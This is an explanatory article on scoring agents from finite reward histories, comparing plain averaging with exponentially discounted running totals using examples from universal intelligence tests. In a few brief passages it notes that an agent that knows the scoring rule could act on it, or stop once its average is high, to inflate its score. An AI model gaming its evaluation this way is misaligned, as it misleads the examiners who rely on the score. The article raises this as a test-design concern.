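# Averaging or discounting: how to score an agent from a finite history of rewards

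## What does it mean to score an agent from its rewards?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes, such as a program playing a game, a robot pressing buttons, or a person or an ape taking the same test as the machines. One common way for an examiner to find out how capable an agent is is to put it in an environment that gives a numerical reward after each action, let it run for a while, and look at the rewards it collected. The examiner usually wants a single number rather than a list of rewards. A scoring rule, which some papers call a payoff function, is a formula that turns the list into that number.

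The obvious scoring rules add up the rewards or average them. Others give older rewards less weight as new ones come in. The choice of rule can lead to very different judgments about which of two agents did better, and an agent that knows or guesses the rule may behave differently under each.

### Actions, observations and rewards

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how agents learn from reward and punishment. Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate it with a guessing game in *Universal Intelligence*, which proposes a formal definition of machine intelligence. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. The guess is the action, the way the coins landed is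 the observation, and the reward is one dollar for a correct guess and zero otherwise.

One such round is an interaction, or step. Write aᵢ, oᵢ and rᵢ for the action, observation and reward of interaction i. A test of n interactions gives the examiner the rewards r₁, r₂, …, rₙ. The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards up to the end of the test. Authors differ on what comes first within a step. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, start with a reward. In one of their examples, the examiner hands a chimpanzee a banana before the animal has done anything. They regard the order as mostly a matter of taste.

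The chimpanzee example also shows why researchers use rewards. The chimpanzee faces three cells, one of which contains a ball, and three buttons. It gets a banana whenever it presses the button that matches the ball's cell. Nobody can explain this rule to a chimpanzee in words, so it has to learn the rule from the bananas. This method works for almost any kind of subject, but Legg and Hutter note a drawback, which is that the examiner can't easily tell whether an agent is bad at the task or slow to find out what the task is.

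Formally, an agent is a policy, a function that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment is a function that takes the history, including the latest action, and gives a probability for each possible observation and reward. Neither definition restricts how the agent or environment works internally. Because the policy can depend on the whole history, an agent can change its behavior in response to past rewards. In the coin game, a player who notices too many heads can conclude that the coins are biased and switch from guessing 1 to guessing 2.

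Since both functions can involve chance, the same agent in the same environment may collect different rewards on different runs. The expected value of a score is its average over all possible runs, each weighted by its probability. Two fair coins show exactly one head half the time, so a player who always guesses 1 expects 50 cents a round, or 50 dollars over a hundred rounds. A player who always guesses 0 expects half that. In any one run of a hundred rounds, the first player might well win 46 dollars, or 55. Most theorems about scoring rules concern the expected score, but an examiner with one finite history has only the score from that run.

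Even when an agent's whole reward history is known, doing well can mean more than one thing. Legg and Hutter describe an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every interaction, and another that spends its first 80 interactions exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 interactions the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. The second overtakes the first after interaction 640, and after 1,000 it has 936 to the first agent's 900. Averaging gives the same rankings as summing, because both agents have had the same number of interactions. The ranking here depends on when the test stops and how much the examiner cares about the early steps. At interaction 100 the second agent is behind on both the sum and the average, but it is already earning more per step, so a score in which old rewards lose weight fast enough would put it ahead.

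### The agent's goal and the examiner's measure

A designer can build a formula over rewards into an agent as its goal, the quantity its learning algorithm is meant to maximize. An outside examiner can also use such a formula afterward to measure how well the agent did.

*On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time* (Hernández-Orallo, 2010) relies heavily on this distinction between training an agent and grading it. The standard reinforcement learning formula for training is forward discounting, which gives later rewards smaller weights than earlier ones. Hernández-Orallo accepts it for that purpose and expects agents built on it to do well in his own test setting, but he objects to using it as the external measure. These positions are compatible because a formula that works well for training can still be a poor way to grade the result.

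In practice, researchers do train an agent with one formula and score it with another. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave the same test to twenty people and to Q-learning, a well-known algorithm that estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation. They ran the algorithm with a discount factor of 0.35, so a reward three steps further off counted for only about 4% as much. Then they scored it by the unweighted average of its rewards in each exercise. They had chosen 0.35 by trying 400 combinations of discount factor and learning rate and keeping one that suited this kind of exercise, not by judging what future rewards are worth. The average was what they wanted to know, and they could use it to score the people too, who had no discount factor to set.

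So an argument for or against a formula as the examiner's measure needs separate support before it applies to the same formula as the agent's goal, and vice versa. The two roles can overlap, though. If an agent can work out how the examiner will score it and cares about the result, it has a reason to act on the scoring rule directly, which makes the measure part of its goal.

### How the test ends

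The way a test ends decides how long the history is, and whether the agent has any say in that.

The simplest arrangement is a fixed number of interactions. The comparison by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues used seven exercises of 20 to 80 steps each, 350 steps in all. They estimated four seconds per action for a human, or a little over twenty minutes in total. Every examinee produces a history of the same length, so totals and averages rank them identically within an exercise. If the agent also knows the number of steps, it can explore early, collect rewards later, and avoid giving up reward for gains that would come only after the last step. However, the examiner needs some idea of the agent's speed beforehand because, as Hernández-Orallo notes, a fixed number of steps could take an unknown agent milliseconds or years.

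An examiner can also end the test after any interaction, at a moment the agent can't foresee. The agent then can't save its effort for a known finish, and the scoring rule has to give a sensible number for a history of any length.

In a test limited by clock time, the examiner sets a duration, and the number of interactions depends on how fast the agent acts. Hernández-Orallo requires the environment to respond immediately, so that only the agent causes delay. In one of his examples, one robot presses a button three times a second and another ten times a second, so after thirty seconds their histories contain 90 and 300 interactions. An agent's speed may reflect how much computation it needs, but the agent may also choose to speed up, slow down or stop based on its rewards so far.

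Hernández-Orallo and Dowe consider two ways to remove this choice. The examiner could set a time-out for each action and, if the agent misses it, give a reward of 0 or pick a random action for the agent. But a time-out that suits a person is far too long for a program. The examiner could also divide the test into slots of fixed length with one action in each, but fast agents would then sit idle for part of each slot. They find neither option very practical for a test meant for subjects of any speed. If agents run at their own pace instead, their histories will differ in length, and the scoring rule must account for that.

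In Hernández-Orallo's setting, the test stops after a period of clock time whose length the agent never learns. He needs this because he is designing for an anytime test, which the examiner can interrupt at any moment to get an approximate score. The score becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe adapt the idea from anytime algorithms, which can be halted at any point and still give a reasonable answer for the time spent.

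Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011), in *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, ran several agents for 10,000 steps in a small artificial world with rewards between −1 and 1, and tracked each agent's average reward so far. At first the averages swung widely. The average of an agent acting at random soon settled close to 0, its expected average in that world, while Q-learning's climbed slowly to about 0.625. A score taken after only a few steps would have reflected mostly luck. But Q-learning's score also changed partly because the agent was still learning, so a longer test measures something slightly different as well as being more precise.

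### Four students, two rankings

Hernández-Orallo introduces the choice of scoring rule with a classroom example. Four students take the same half-hour test on a subject that is new to them. They get exercises one at a time, and as soon as they finish one, they receive a mark between 0 and 1 and the next exercise. They don't know when time will run out.

| Student | Exercises done | Total | Average |
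|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 10 | 2/3 |
| Second | 42 | 18 | 3/7 |
| Third | 5 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Fourth | 5,000 | 50 | 1/100 |

The fourth student, who answered at random and very fast, has the highest total, followed by the second, the first and the third. Ranking the students by average reverses this order.

Dividing each total by the time taken doesn't settle how to score the agents. Everyone had the same half hour, so points per hour (20, 36, 8 and 100) are just double the totals. Hernández-Orallo also considers a formula that combines accuracy and speed, and concludes that no such formula is valid for all tasks and all kinds of agent.

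Which ranking is right depends on what the marks stand for. If each point were a parcel delivered, the total would be the right score, and fifty would beat four however many attempts they took. If the examiner wants to know who has understood the subject, ranking the random guesser first is plainly wrong, and the average looks much better. The average is less reliable in a short test, though. The third student's 4/5 comes from only five exercises, so a single different mark could change it by as much as 1/5.

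Neither column uses the order of the marks. The third student, who got everything right after an early mistake, would also have scored 4/5 by solving the first four exercises and failing the last. An examiner who wants to know how good the student is by the end of the half hour might reasonably score those two histories differently, and some scoring rules do.

The average reward is the sum of all the rewards in the history divided by the number of interactions. The halved running total starts at zero. At each interaction, the examiner halves it and then adds the new reward, so the latest rewards count most.

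## How does each rule weigh the rewards?

Both rules multiply each reward by a weight and add up the results, so they differ only in their weights. After n interactions, the average reward is

(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

and every reward has weight 1/n. In a test of eight interactions each reward counts for an eighth of the score, and in a test of a thousand it counts for a thousandth. The weights shrink as the history grows, but they shrink together, so the first reward always matters exactly as much as the last. The formula breaks down for an agent that never acts, and Hernández-Orallo simply sets the score to 0 in that case.

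If ρ is the halved running total and r is the new reward, the update at each interaction is

ρ ← ρ/2 + r

A reward enters the score at full value. One interaction later only half of it is left, then a quarter, then an eighth. The reward from k steps ago therefore has weight 2⁻ᵏ, and after n interactions

ρ = rₙ + rₙ₋₁/2 + rₙ₋₂/4 + … + r₁/2ⁿ⁻¹

The latest reward has weight 1 in a test of three interactions and also in a test of three thousand.

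An agent that earns 1 every time has a halved running total of 1, then 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and it gets ever closer to 2 without reaching it. So the score isn't on the same scale as the rewards. One way to fix this is to halve after adding the new reward instead of before:

ρ ← (ρ + r)/2

The weights are now 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This score is always half the other score, so it ranks agents in the same order, and it stays between 0 and 1 if the rewards do. But it starts too low. An agent whose only reward so far is a 1 scores 0.5, and after three perfect interactions it scores only 0.875.

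The other way is to divide the halved running total by the sum of its weights, which is 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ after n interactions. After three perfect interactions, that gives 1.75/1.75 = 1. An agent that always earns the same reward gets that reward as its score from the first step on. The divisor is 1.998 after ten interactions, so in a long test dividing does little more than halve every agent's score. It matters more when the test is short or the agents' histories differ in length.

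Dividing the halved running total by the number of interactions would be a mistake. With rewards of at most 1, the total stays below 2, so every score would approach 0 as the test went on. A perfect agent would score about 0.02 after 100 interactions.

The update ρ ← (ρ + r)/2 moves the score halfway from its old value to each new reward. The average can also be updated one reward at a time, but the nth reward moves it only 1/n of the way. With rewards between 0 and 1, the hundredth reward can change the average by at most 0.01, but it can change the first score by as much as 0.5.

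### Slower fading

Halving at each step shrinks the weight of old rewards quickly. An examiner can instead use any factor β between 0 and 1, so that the reward from k steps ago has weight βᵏ.

Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, use a formula of this kind. They want to find traffic norms, such as giving way to the left, that self-interested drivers would stick to, and they try out candidate norms on simulated cars. When two cars meet at a junction, each gets 0 if they collide. If they don't collide, a car that drives on gets 1 and a car that stops gets 0.7. To estimate how well a given combination of norms works, their system takes the rewards from the k encounters in which cars used it and computes

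(rₖ + βrₖ₋₁ + β²rₖ₋₂ + … + βᵏ⁻¹r₁) / (1 + β + β² + … + βᵏ⁻¹)

They weight recent rewards more heavily because they consider them more informative than old ones. In their worked example, β is 0.9 and both cars stopped in each of two encounters, so each car's payoff is (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.7)/1.9 = 0.7.

Any other factor would also have given 0.7, because the two rewards are equal. The weights matter if one of the encounters goes wrong, and Morales and colleagues allow for accidents such as failing brakes. If the cars had collided in the first encounter and stopped safely in the second, the payoff would be 0.37, compared with 0.33 if the collision had come second. The plain average is 0.35 in both cases. A factor of 0.5 would widen the gap, giving 0.47 and 0.23.

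Setting β to 1 in this formula gives the plain average, and setting it to 0 leaves only the latest reward. Averaging and halving are therefore the same rule with β set to 1 and 0.5, and many other values are possible between them. In a long history, the sum of the weights approaches 1/(1 − β), which is 2 for halving, 10 for a factor of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. This sum is a common measure of the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps that have most of the weight. With halving, the latest two rewards have three quarters of the weight. With 0.9, the latest ten have about 65%, compared with 1% in a plain average of a thousand rewards.

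In all of these formulas, old rewards lose weight with each interaction rather than with elapsed time. For example, a running total that is halved at each interaction doesn't change while the agent pauses for a minute.

### Discounting in opposite directions

Forward discounting uses the same kind of weights from the other end. Applied to a finished history with discount factor γ, it gives

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

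With γ = 1/2, discounting gives the same weights as the halved running total, but in reverse order. The first reward has weight 1, and the last has weight 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

People use "discounting" both for weighting early rewards more and for weighting recent rewards more. Hernández-Orallo's "discounted reward" and Morales and colleagues' "discounted average reward" are both weighted sums divided by the sum of their weights, and both have a discount factor. Hernández-Orallo's weights typically get smaller from the first interaction onward, while Morales and colleagues' weights get larger toward the latest encounter. So an examiner who reads that someone discounted an agent's rewards by 0.9 per step still has to find out whether the earliest or latest rewards counted most.

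Both uses give the most weight to the reward nearest the present, so they conflict less than they seem to. An agent choosing an action has its rewards ahead of it, and forward discounting gives the most weight to the next one. The agent reapplies the formula at every step, so the heaviest weight moves forward with it. An examiner at the end of a test is looking back at the rewards, and the halved running total gives the most weight to the latest one. Applying the agent's formula once to the whole record is a problem for the examiner because it gives the most weight to the first interactions, when, as Hernández-Orallo points out, the agent is typically still exploring.

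The Q-learning algorithm that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested discounts in both directions. Its discount factor of 0.35 applies to future rewards, and its learning rate of 0.05 discounts past experience. Each time the algorithm revises its estimate for an action in some situation, it keeps 95% of the old estimate and takes 5% from the new experience. The weight of old experience is therefore multiplied by 0.95 at each revision, which is backward discounting with a fairly long horizon.

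Forward discounting can also be hidden in the environment. Legg and Hutter proposed using only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, which lets the examiner simply add up the rewards without choosing a discount factor. Hernández-Orallo objects that any environment can easily be turned into one of these by dividing the rewards by something like 2ⁱ, where i is the number of the interaction. If the original rewards lie between 0 and 1, the new ones can't add up to more than 1. The examiner's formula then contains no discounting, but the first reward still counts twice as much as the second.

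### Two agents with the same average

Suppose agent A earns 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and agent B earns 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. Both average 0.5.

A's halved running total climbs to 1.875 over the first four interactions. Each later interaction halves it and adds nothing, so it falls to 0.938, 0.469, 0.234 and finally 0.117. B's total stays at 0 for four interactions and then climbs to 1.875, sixteen times A's final score. Forward halving instead gives A 1.875 and B 0.117.

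| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Halved running total | 0.117 | 1.875 |
| Halved running total, divided by the sum of its weights | 0.059 | 0.941 |
| Backward discounting by 0.9, divided by the sum of its weights | 0.396 | 0.604 |
| Forward halving | 1.875 | 0.117 |

The scores differ even more along the way than at the end. After five interactions, A has four successes and an average of 0.8, while B has one success and an average of 0.2. But B already leads on the halved running total, 1 to 0.938. With a factor of 0.9, B doesn't take the lead until the seventh interaction. B's average doesn't equal A's until the eighth.

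Whether B deserves to be so far ahead depends on why its rewards changed. If B worked out the task after four attempts, 0.941 describes its current ability much better than 0.5 does. If the task became easier at the fifth interaction, the examiner can learn much less about B from the same eight rewards. The examiner can't determine which of these happened by choosing different weights.

### Why the latest difference decides

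When all rewards are 0 or 1 and two agents have histories of the same length, the agent that earned the 1 in the most recent interaction where their rewards differ has the higher halved running total. Earlier rewards can't change that order, which is why B's single success outweighed A's four.

To prove this, we can compare the histories of two agents, X and Y, backward from the end until the rewards differ. Say this happens at interaction m out of n, where X earned 1 and Y earned 0.

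After m the rewards are identical, so they add the same amount to both scores. Interaction m gives X a lead of w = 1/2ⁿ⁻ᵐ. Y can have gained at most one point on X in each of the m − 1 earlier interactions, whose weights are w/2, w/4 and so on down to w/2ᵐ⁻¹. These weights sum to w − w/2ᵐ⁻¹, which is less than w, so X has the higher score.

Another way to see this is to write the rewards with the latest first and read them as a binary number. A's history becomes 00001111, which is 15, and B's becomes 11110000, which is 240. Dividing by 128 gives the halved running totals of 0.117 and 1.875. The larger of two binary numbers of equal length is the one with a 1 in the first place where they differ. The 256 possible histories of eight rewards of 0 or 1 therefore have 256 different scores, while the average has only nine possible values.

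The halved running total can produce strange rankings. Suppose one agent succeeds 99 times and then fails, and another fails 99 times and then succeeds. Their averages are 0.99 and 0.01, but the second agent ranks higher on the halved running total. It scores 1, and the first agent scores 1 − 1/2⁹⁹, which is so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic would round both to 1. An examiner who looks at these scores would conclude that the two agents are about equally good, even though their averages are far apart.

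The result also holds for factors below 1/2, but it fails for every factor above 1/2. If the latest difference has weight 1, the interactions before it have weights β, β², β³, ..., which in a long history add up to nearly β/(1 − β). At β = 1/2 that limit is 1, and the sum never reaches it. For any larger factor the limit is above 1, so enough earlier successes will outweigh the latest one. It takes five at 0.51 and two at 0.9. At 0.9 an agent with rewards of 1, 1, 0 scores 0.81 + 0.9 = 1.71, while an agent with 0, 0, 1 scores 1. At 1/2 the first agent scores 0.75 and the second still scores 1, so the ranking is reversed.

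The result also fails for graded rewards, even with halving. An agent that earns 1 and then 0.4 has a halved running total of 0.9. An agent that earns 0 and then 0.5 has a total of only 0.5, even though it did slightly better on the latest interaction. This restriction matters because the intelligence tests that use halving have graded rewards.

### What the intelligence tests halve

In those tests, the halving applies to rewards that the agent hasn't collected yet.

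The tests come from Anytime Universal Intelligence, or ANYNT, a Spanish research project that set out to build a single intelligence test for people, animals and machines. Hernández-Orallo (2010) proposed a general family of environments for such tests in *A (hopefully) Unbiased Universal Environment Class for Measuring Intelligence*. Insa Cabrera (2010) then described the family in detail in *Una arquitectura para la evaluación de sistemas inteligentes* and wrote a program based on it for his degree project in Valencia.

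In these environments, the agent and two special characters, Good and Evil, move around a set of connected cells. At each interaction, Good leaves a positive reward in its cell and Evil leaves a negative one, neither larger than 1/2 in size. The environment halves the rewards in all the other cells, so Good and Evil each leave a trail of shrinking rewards. When the agent enters a cell, it takes the reward there, and the cell goes back to 0.

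Insa Cabrera adds each reward the agent takes to its accumulated total without halving that total. At the end he divides it by the number of interactions, with an adjustment meant to stop agents from easing off once they have scored well. His description of the program's main loop also puts the halving in the cells, where the last operation of each cycle divides every cell's reward by 2 and sets it to 0 wherever there is an agent. He doesn't offer halving the agent's total as an alternative in either passage.

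If Good leaves a reward of 1/2, the agent gets 1/4 if it reaches the reward after one halving and 1/8 after two, so the size of the reward depends on how long it lay in the cell. Once the agent has collected the reward, it counts the same in the average whether the test ends immediately or much later. If the running total were halved instead, the reward would keep shrinking after the agent had collected it.

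The scores can be very different in Insa Cabrera's simplest environment, which has two cells. In one version, Good and Evil never move. An agent that starts in Evil's cell and moves to Good's gets 1/2, then 0 for staying there, because Good leaves nothing in a cell it shares with the agent. If the agent gets the 1/2 in the first of ten interactions, its final average is 0.05, while its halved running total would be about 0.001. In another version, Good and Evil swap cells every time, and an agent that keeps moving to the correct cell can earn 1/2 at each interaction. Its average is 0.5, and its halved running total would be just under 1.

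*The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) describes the cell rewards a little more generally. The environment divides them by a constant, such as 2, and if the constant were infinite, Good and Evil would leave no trail. The paper uses ρ for the agent's accumulated reward, which is a plain sum rather than the halved running total. This paper too divides the sum by the number of interactions.

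After each move, the prototype deletes all the old cell rewards instead of halving them, and keeps only the ones that Good and Evil have just left. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues used this version to compare people with Q-learning, so the rewards they averaged had never been halved.

These descriptions therefore give no precedent for halving an agent's own score. The payoff that Morales and colleagues use for traffic norms is a much closer match. If β were 1/2 instead of 0.9, that payoff would equal the halved running total divided by the sum of its weights.

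## Why divide by the number of interactions?

Total reward works as a score when all agents get the same number of interactions. When they don't, the total depends heavily on how often each agent acted, as with the student who answered 5,000 exercises at random.

Hernández-Orallo's two robots, which press buttons three and ten times a second, show the same problem. In their environment, a ball alternates between two cells, and the agent has three buttons. It earns 0.1 for pressing the first button while the ball is in the first cell, or the second button while the ball is in the second, and 0 otherwise. The slower robot always presses the first button. It is right half the time, so it collects 4.5 in thirty seconds. The faster one presses buttons at random. It is right about a third of the time, so it collects 10 on average over the same period.

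Even if the slower robot pressed the right button every time, it would collect only 9 and still have the lower total. Dividing by the number of presses ranks the robots more sensibly. One that is always right scores 0.1, one that always presses the first button scores 0.05, and the random one scores 0.033.

### Totals grow with the test

The random robot's expected total doubles to 20 if the test lasts a minute, although the robot has learned nothing. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that when all rewards are positive, a total can rise because the agent is acting better or because it has had more turns. The total is therefore a poor score for an anytime test, where extra time is supposed to make the score more reliable rather than bigger.

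To argue against formulas that combine speed and accuracy, Hernández-Orallo gives the example of a student who does four million exercises at random in half an hour and gets 4,000 right. The student's success rate is only one in a thousand, but if the score keeps rising with speed, someone who guesses fast enough will outscore everyone who understood the subject.

He also expects positive totals to change how living subjects behave. A child or a chimpanzee that can only gain by acting will tend to act fast and rashly.

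### Capping the total at 1

This problem is extreme in Legg and Hutter's theoretical measure, because the agent interacts with each environment forever. An agent that earns 1 at every step then has an infinite total, and so does an agent that earns 1 at every tenth step. Capping the sum of an environment's rewards at 1 keeps the total finite.

If rewards are never negative and their total is capped at 1, at most 100 interactions can give a reward of 0.01 or more, and at most 1,000 can give 0.001 or more. In an environment that runs forever, almost all rewards must therefore be close to zero.

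In an example from Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, a ball appears at random in one of three cells. The reward for pressing the matching button is 1/2 on the first press, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third, and so on. A robot that always presses the same button is right a third of the time, so its expected total is 1/3. Half of that comes from the first press and seven eighths from the first three. If another robot guesses for ten presses, then works out the rule and never makes a mistake again, its expected total is only 0.334, because all the presses after the tenth are worth less than 0.001 together. Legg and Hutter themselves use a similar environment, which pays 2⁻ᵏ in cycle k if the agent's action differs from its previous one.

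Legg and Hutter's measure gives more weight to environments with short descriptions. A capped environment could give no reward for its first thousand steps, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue that an environment generally needs a longer description to delay much of its reward. Environments that give most of their reward early therefore count for most of the score. A clever agent may work out how such an environment behaves only after most of the reward has gone, and then it will score about the same as a random agent.

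Dividing by the number of interactions doesn't help while the total reward is capped at 1, because the average after n interactions is then at most 1/n. Even a perfect agent averages no more than 0.001 after 1,000 interactions. Every agent's average tends to 0, so an examiner who wants to use the average has to drop the cap first.

The cap also fails to give random agents a fixed score, because their totals keep rising as the test goes on, though more and more slowly. As Legg and Hutter acknowledge, a random agent's score isn't always low, because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe exclude these environments by also requiring that, at every point, the agent have at least two possible sequences of actions that lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. The cap allows an environment that gives a reward of 1 after the first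 action and 0 after every later action, but this condition rules it out.

Legg himself dropped the cap when he and Veness turned the theory into a working test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They generated environments by sampling random computer programs, and had no practical way of knowing whether a program's rewards would stay under the cap. They considered forward discounting, but it gives the least weight to the later cycles, when the agent has probably learned the most. They settled on undiscounted rewards between fixed limits, in trials of fixed length, so the sum and the average rank agents identically.

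Researchers still make much the same choice for tasks with no natural end. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) measures performance by average reward, even though all the algorithms it tests discount future rewards.

### Letting rewards fall below zero

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replace the cap on the sum with a limit on each reward, which must lie between −1 and 1. They call such rewards symmetric. An environment is balanced if its rewards are symmetric and a random agent's expected total in it is 0. They score the agent by its average reward, which no longer approaches 0 just because the environment has run out of rewards.

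A negative reward needn't be a punishment, which they consider unethical for living subjects. An examiner testing an ape could give nothing for a reward below −1/3, one piece of fruit for a reward between −1/3 and 1/3, and two pieces for anything higher.

Their worked example has three cells, three buttons and two balls, one white and one black. Pressing the button for the white ball's cell earns 1, pressing the one for the black ball's cell earns −1, and pressing the one for the empty cell earns 0. The environment chooses at random, with equal chances, among four of the six possible arrangements:

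| Cells 1, 2 and 3 | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, white, black | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Empty, black, white | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| White, empty, black | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| White, black, empty | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Expected average | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

A robot that always presses button 1 has an expected average reward of 1/2, because the white ball is in cell 1 half the time and the black ball never is. The expected average is −1/4 for a robot that always presses button 2 or always presses button 3. A robot that presses at random averages 0 in expectation, the mean of these three values, so the environment is balanced. These robots all ignore the balls, whereas one that observed them and always pressed the button for the white ball would average 1.

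In this example, rewards of −1, 0 and 1 correspond to zero, one and two bananas. Suppose the robot that follows the white ball presses once a second for thirty seconds, while a random robot presses ten times a second. The good robot gets 60 bananas and the random one can expect 300. With symmetric rewards, the good robot's total is 30 and the random robot's expected total is 0, so balancing the environment puts them in the right order. But a fast, mediocre robot can still outscore the good one. A robot that presses button 1 ten times a second expects a total of 150, five times the good robot's total, even though the good robot never makes a mistake. Dividing by the number of presses gives 1 for the good robot and an expected 1/2 for the fast one.

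Balancing and dividing therefore have different effects. Adding 1 to every reward raises an agent's total by the number of interactions, but raises its average by only 1. So the choice of zero can change which agent has the highest total, but within a single environment it never changes how agents rank by average.

When an examiner combines averages from several environments, it matters what random agents score in each one. An average of 0.6 is poor in an environment where random agents get 0.8 and good in one where they get 0.1. If random agents get 0 everywhere, a positive average is always better than chance and needs no separate correction. This doesn't make the environments equally hard, though, and an agent may still be able to raise its average by stopping when its average is high.

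Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's definition requires a random agent's expected score to be 0 only in the limit, as the number of interactions grows. In his paper on fixed periods of time, Hernández-Orallo requires it to be 0 whenever the test stops, for a random agent acting at any constant rate. An examiner who may interrupt the test at any moment needs this stronger version. Otherwise an environment could give high rewards at the start and cancel them with negative rewards later, and every agent would score well in a short test.

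Legg and Veness get a baseline of 0 more easily, and credit the idea of the baseline to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe. The first bit of each of their environment programs determines whether to reverse the sign of all its rewards. A program that gives a reward of 50 at every step is therefore as likely as one that gives −50. Neither environment is balanced, but a random agent's expected reward across the pair is 0. Legg and Veness run every program with both signs to reduce noise.

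Alexander and Hutter (2021) prove a similar result for Legg and Hutter's theoretical measure in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*. If reversing the sign of every reward never changes an environment's complexity, then any agent that ignores its rewards scores 0, and an agent that mistakes punishments for rewards but is otherwise as capable as another gets the negative of the other's score.

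Alexander and Hutter also note that the running total may have no final value if rewards can be negative. For example, if the rewards alternate between −1 and 1 forever, the total alternates between −1 and 0. Alexander and Hutter exclude such environments. An examiner using the average wouldn't have to, because the average after n steps is never more than 1/n away from 0.

Some current tests of AI agents define a score of zero differently. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) studies agents built on large language models that keep learning from their tasks after release. For each task, it takes the difference between the learning agent's result and that of a frozen copy of the original agent, then averages these differences over the whole deployment. A score of 0 means that learning brought no benefit on average. Because both agents get the same tasks, the learning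 agent doesn't get credit if the tasks become easier toward the end.

### How much luck is in the score?

An examiner has only one history per test, so the likely distance between a score and its expected value matters. Assume the rewards are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict the others, and that each has variance σ², the expected squared distance from its mean. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, is the size of a typical error. If an agent earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance is p(1 − p).

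The variance of a weighted sum of independent rewards, each with variance σ², is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. The average gives each of the n rewards a weight of 1/n, so its variance is n × 1/n² × σ², or σ²/n. The typical error therefore shrinks as the test gets longer, and is half as large when the test is four times as long.

In a long test, dividing the halved running total by the sum of its weights gives weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, whose squares add up to 1/3. The variance starts at σ² after one reward, falls to about 0.35σ² after five, and then stays near σ²/3 however long the test goes on.

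Statisticians call this kind of score an exponentially weighted moving average, and manufacturers use it to detect when a machine has drifted off target. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* shows that if the newest observation has weight λ, the variance settles at λσ²/(2 − λ), which is σ²/3 when λ is 1/2. According to SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, part of a statistics program's manual, such a score has the same long-run control limits as a plain average of the latest w observations if λ = 2/(w + 1). Halving corresponds to w = 3, so even after ten thousand interactions a halved score is as noisy as an average of three rewards.

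If one agent succeeds 70% of the time and another succeeds 50% of the time, the better agent should get 20 more successes on average over 100 interactions each. The variance of the difference is 100 × (0.21 + 0.25) = 46, so its standard deviation is about 6.8. Chance would have to shift the result by nearly three standard deviations to erase the lead, so the average ranks the agents in the wrong order only about 0.2% of the time.

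With halving, the latest interaction in which the two rewards differ decides the order. In a given interaction, the chance that the better agent succeeds and the worse one fails is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the chance of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. So when the rewards differ, the worse agent gets the higher reward 0.15/(0.35 + 0.15) = 30% of the time. Halving therefore misranks the agents 30% of the time after 100 interactions, and this rate would be the same after a million.

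In very short tests the average isn't reliable either. After ten interactions it puts the worse agent ahead about 12% of the time and produces a tie about as often. But an examiner using the average can get a more accurate result by continuing the test.

Independence is a reasonable assumption for many tests of language-model agents. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) describes how benchmarks typically score each task separately and start it with a fresh agent, which can't carry anything over from the previous task. The same paper groups related tasks into four sequences of 21 to 44 tasks, so that an agent can learn from one task to the next. If the results were independent, the success rate over 22 tasks could have a standard deviation of up to 0.11, which is enough to hide a modest difference between two agents in a single run. The standard deviation of a halved score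 could be 0.29.

Successive rewards are often related, for example when an agent wanders into a good part of a maze and stays there. This makes both scores noisier. If rewards came in runs of ten identical values, the average of n rewards would be about as noisy as the average of n/10 independent ones. At the end of a run, the halved score would depend almost entirely on that run, and its variance would be close to σ². A longer test would still reduce the noise in the average, but not in the halved score.

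### When the agent changes during the test

The strong results for the average assume that the agent's ability stays the same. If the agent is learning, its average mixes its early mistakes with its current performance.

Legg and Hutter's slow explorer averages 0.2 for 80 steps and then earns 1 on every step, so exploring leaves it 64 points short of what it would have earned at 1 per step from the start. Its average after n steps, once it has finished exploring, is therefore 64/n below its current level of 1. The shortfall is 0.64 after 100 steps, 0.1 after 640 and 0.01 after 6,400. A 100-step test badly understates how good the agent has become, but if an agent learns for a while and then settles down, a long enough test makes the shortfall negligible.

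Decline is a worse problem for the average, because the better the agent's record was, the longer its average stays high. Suppose an agent succeeds 900 times in a row and then fails every time. Its average is still 0.9 after 100 failures and reaches 0.5 only after 900. The halved score falls to 0.5 after one failure and below 0.001 after ten.

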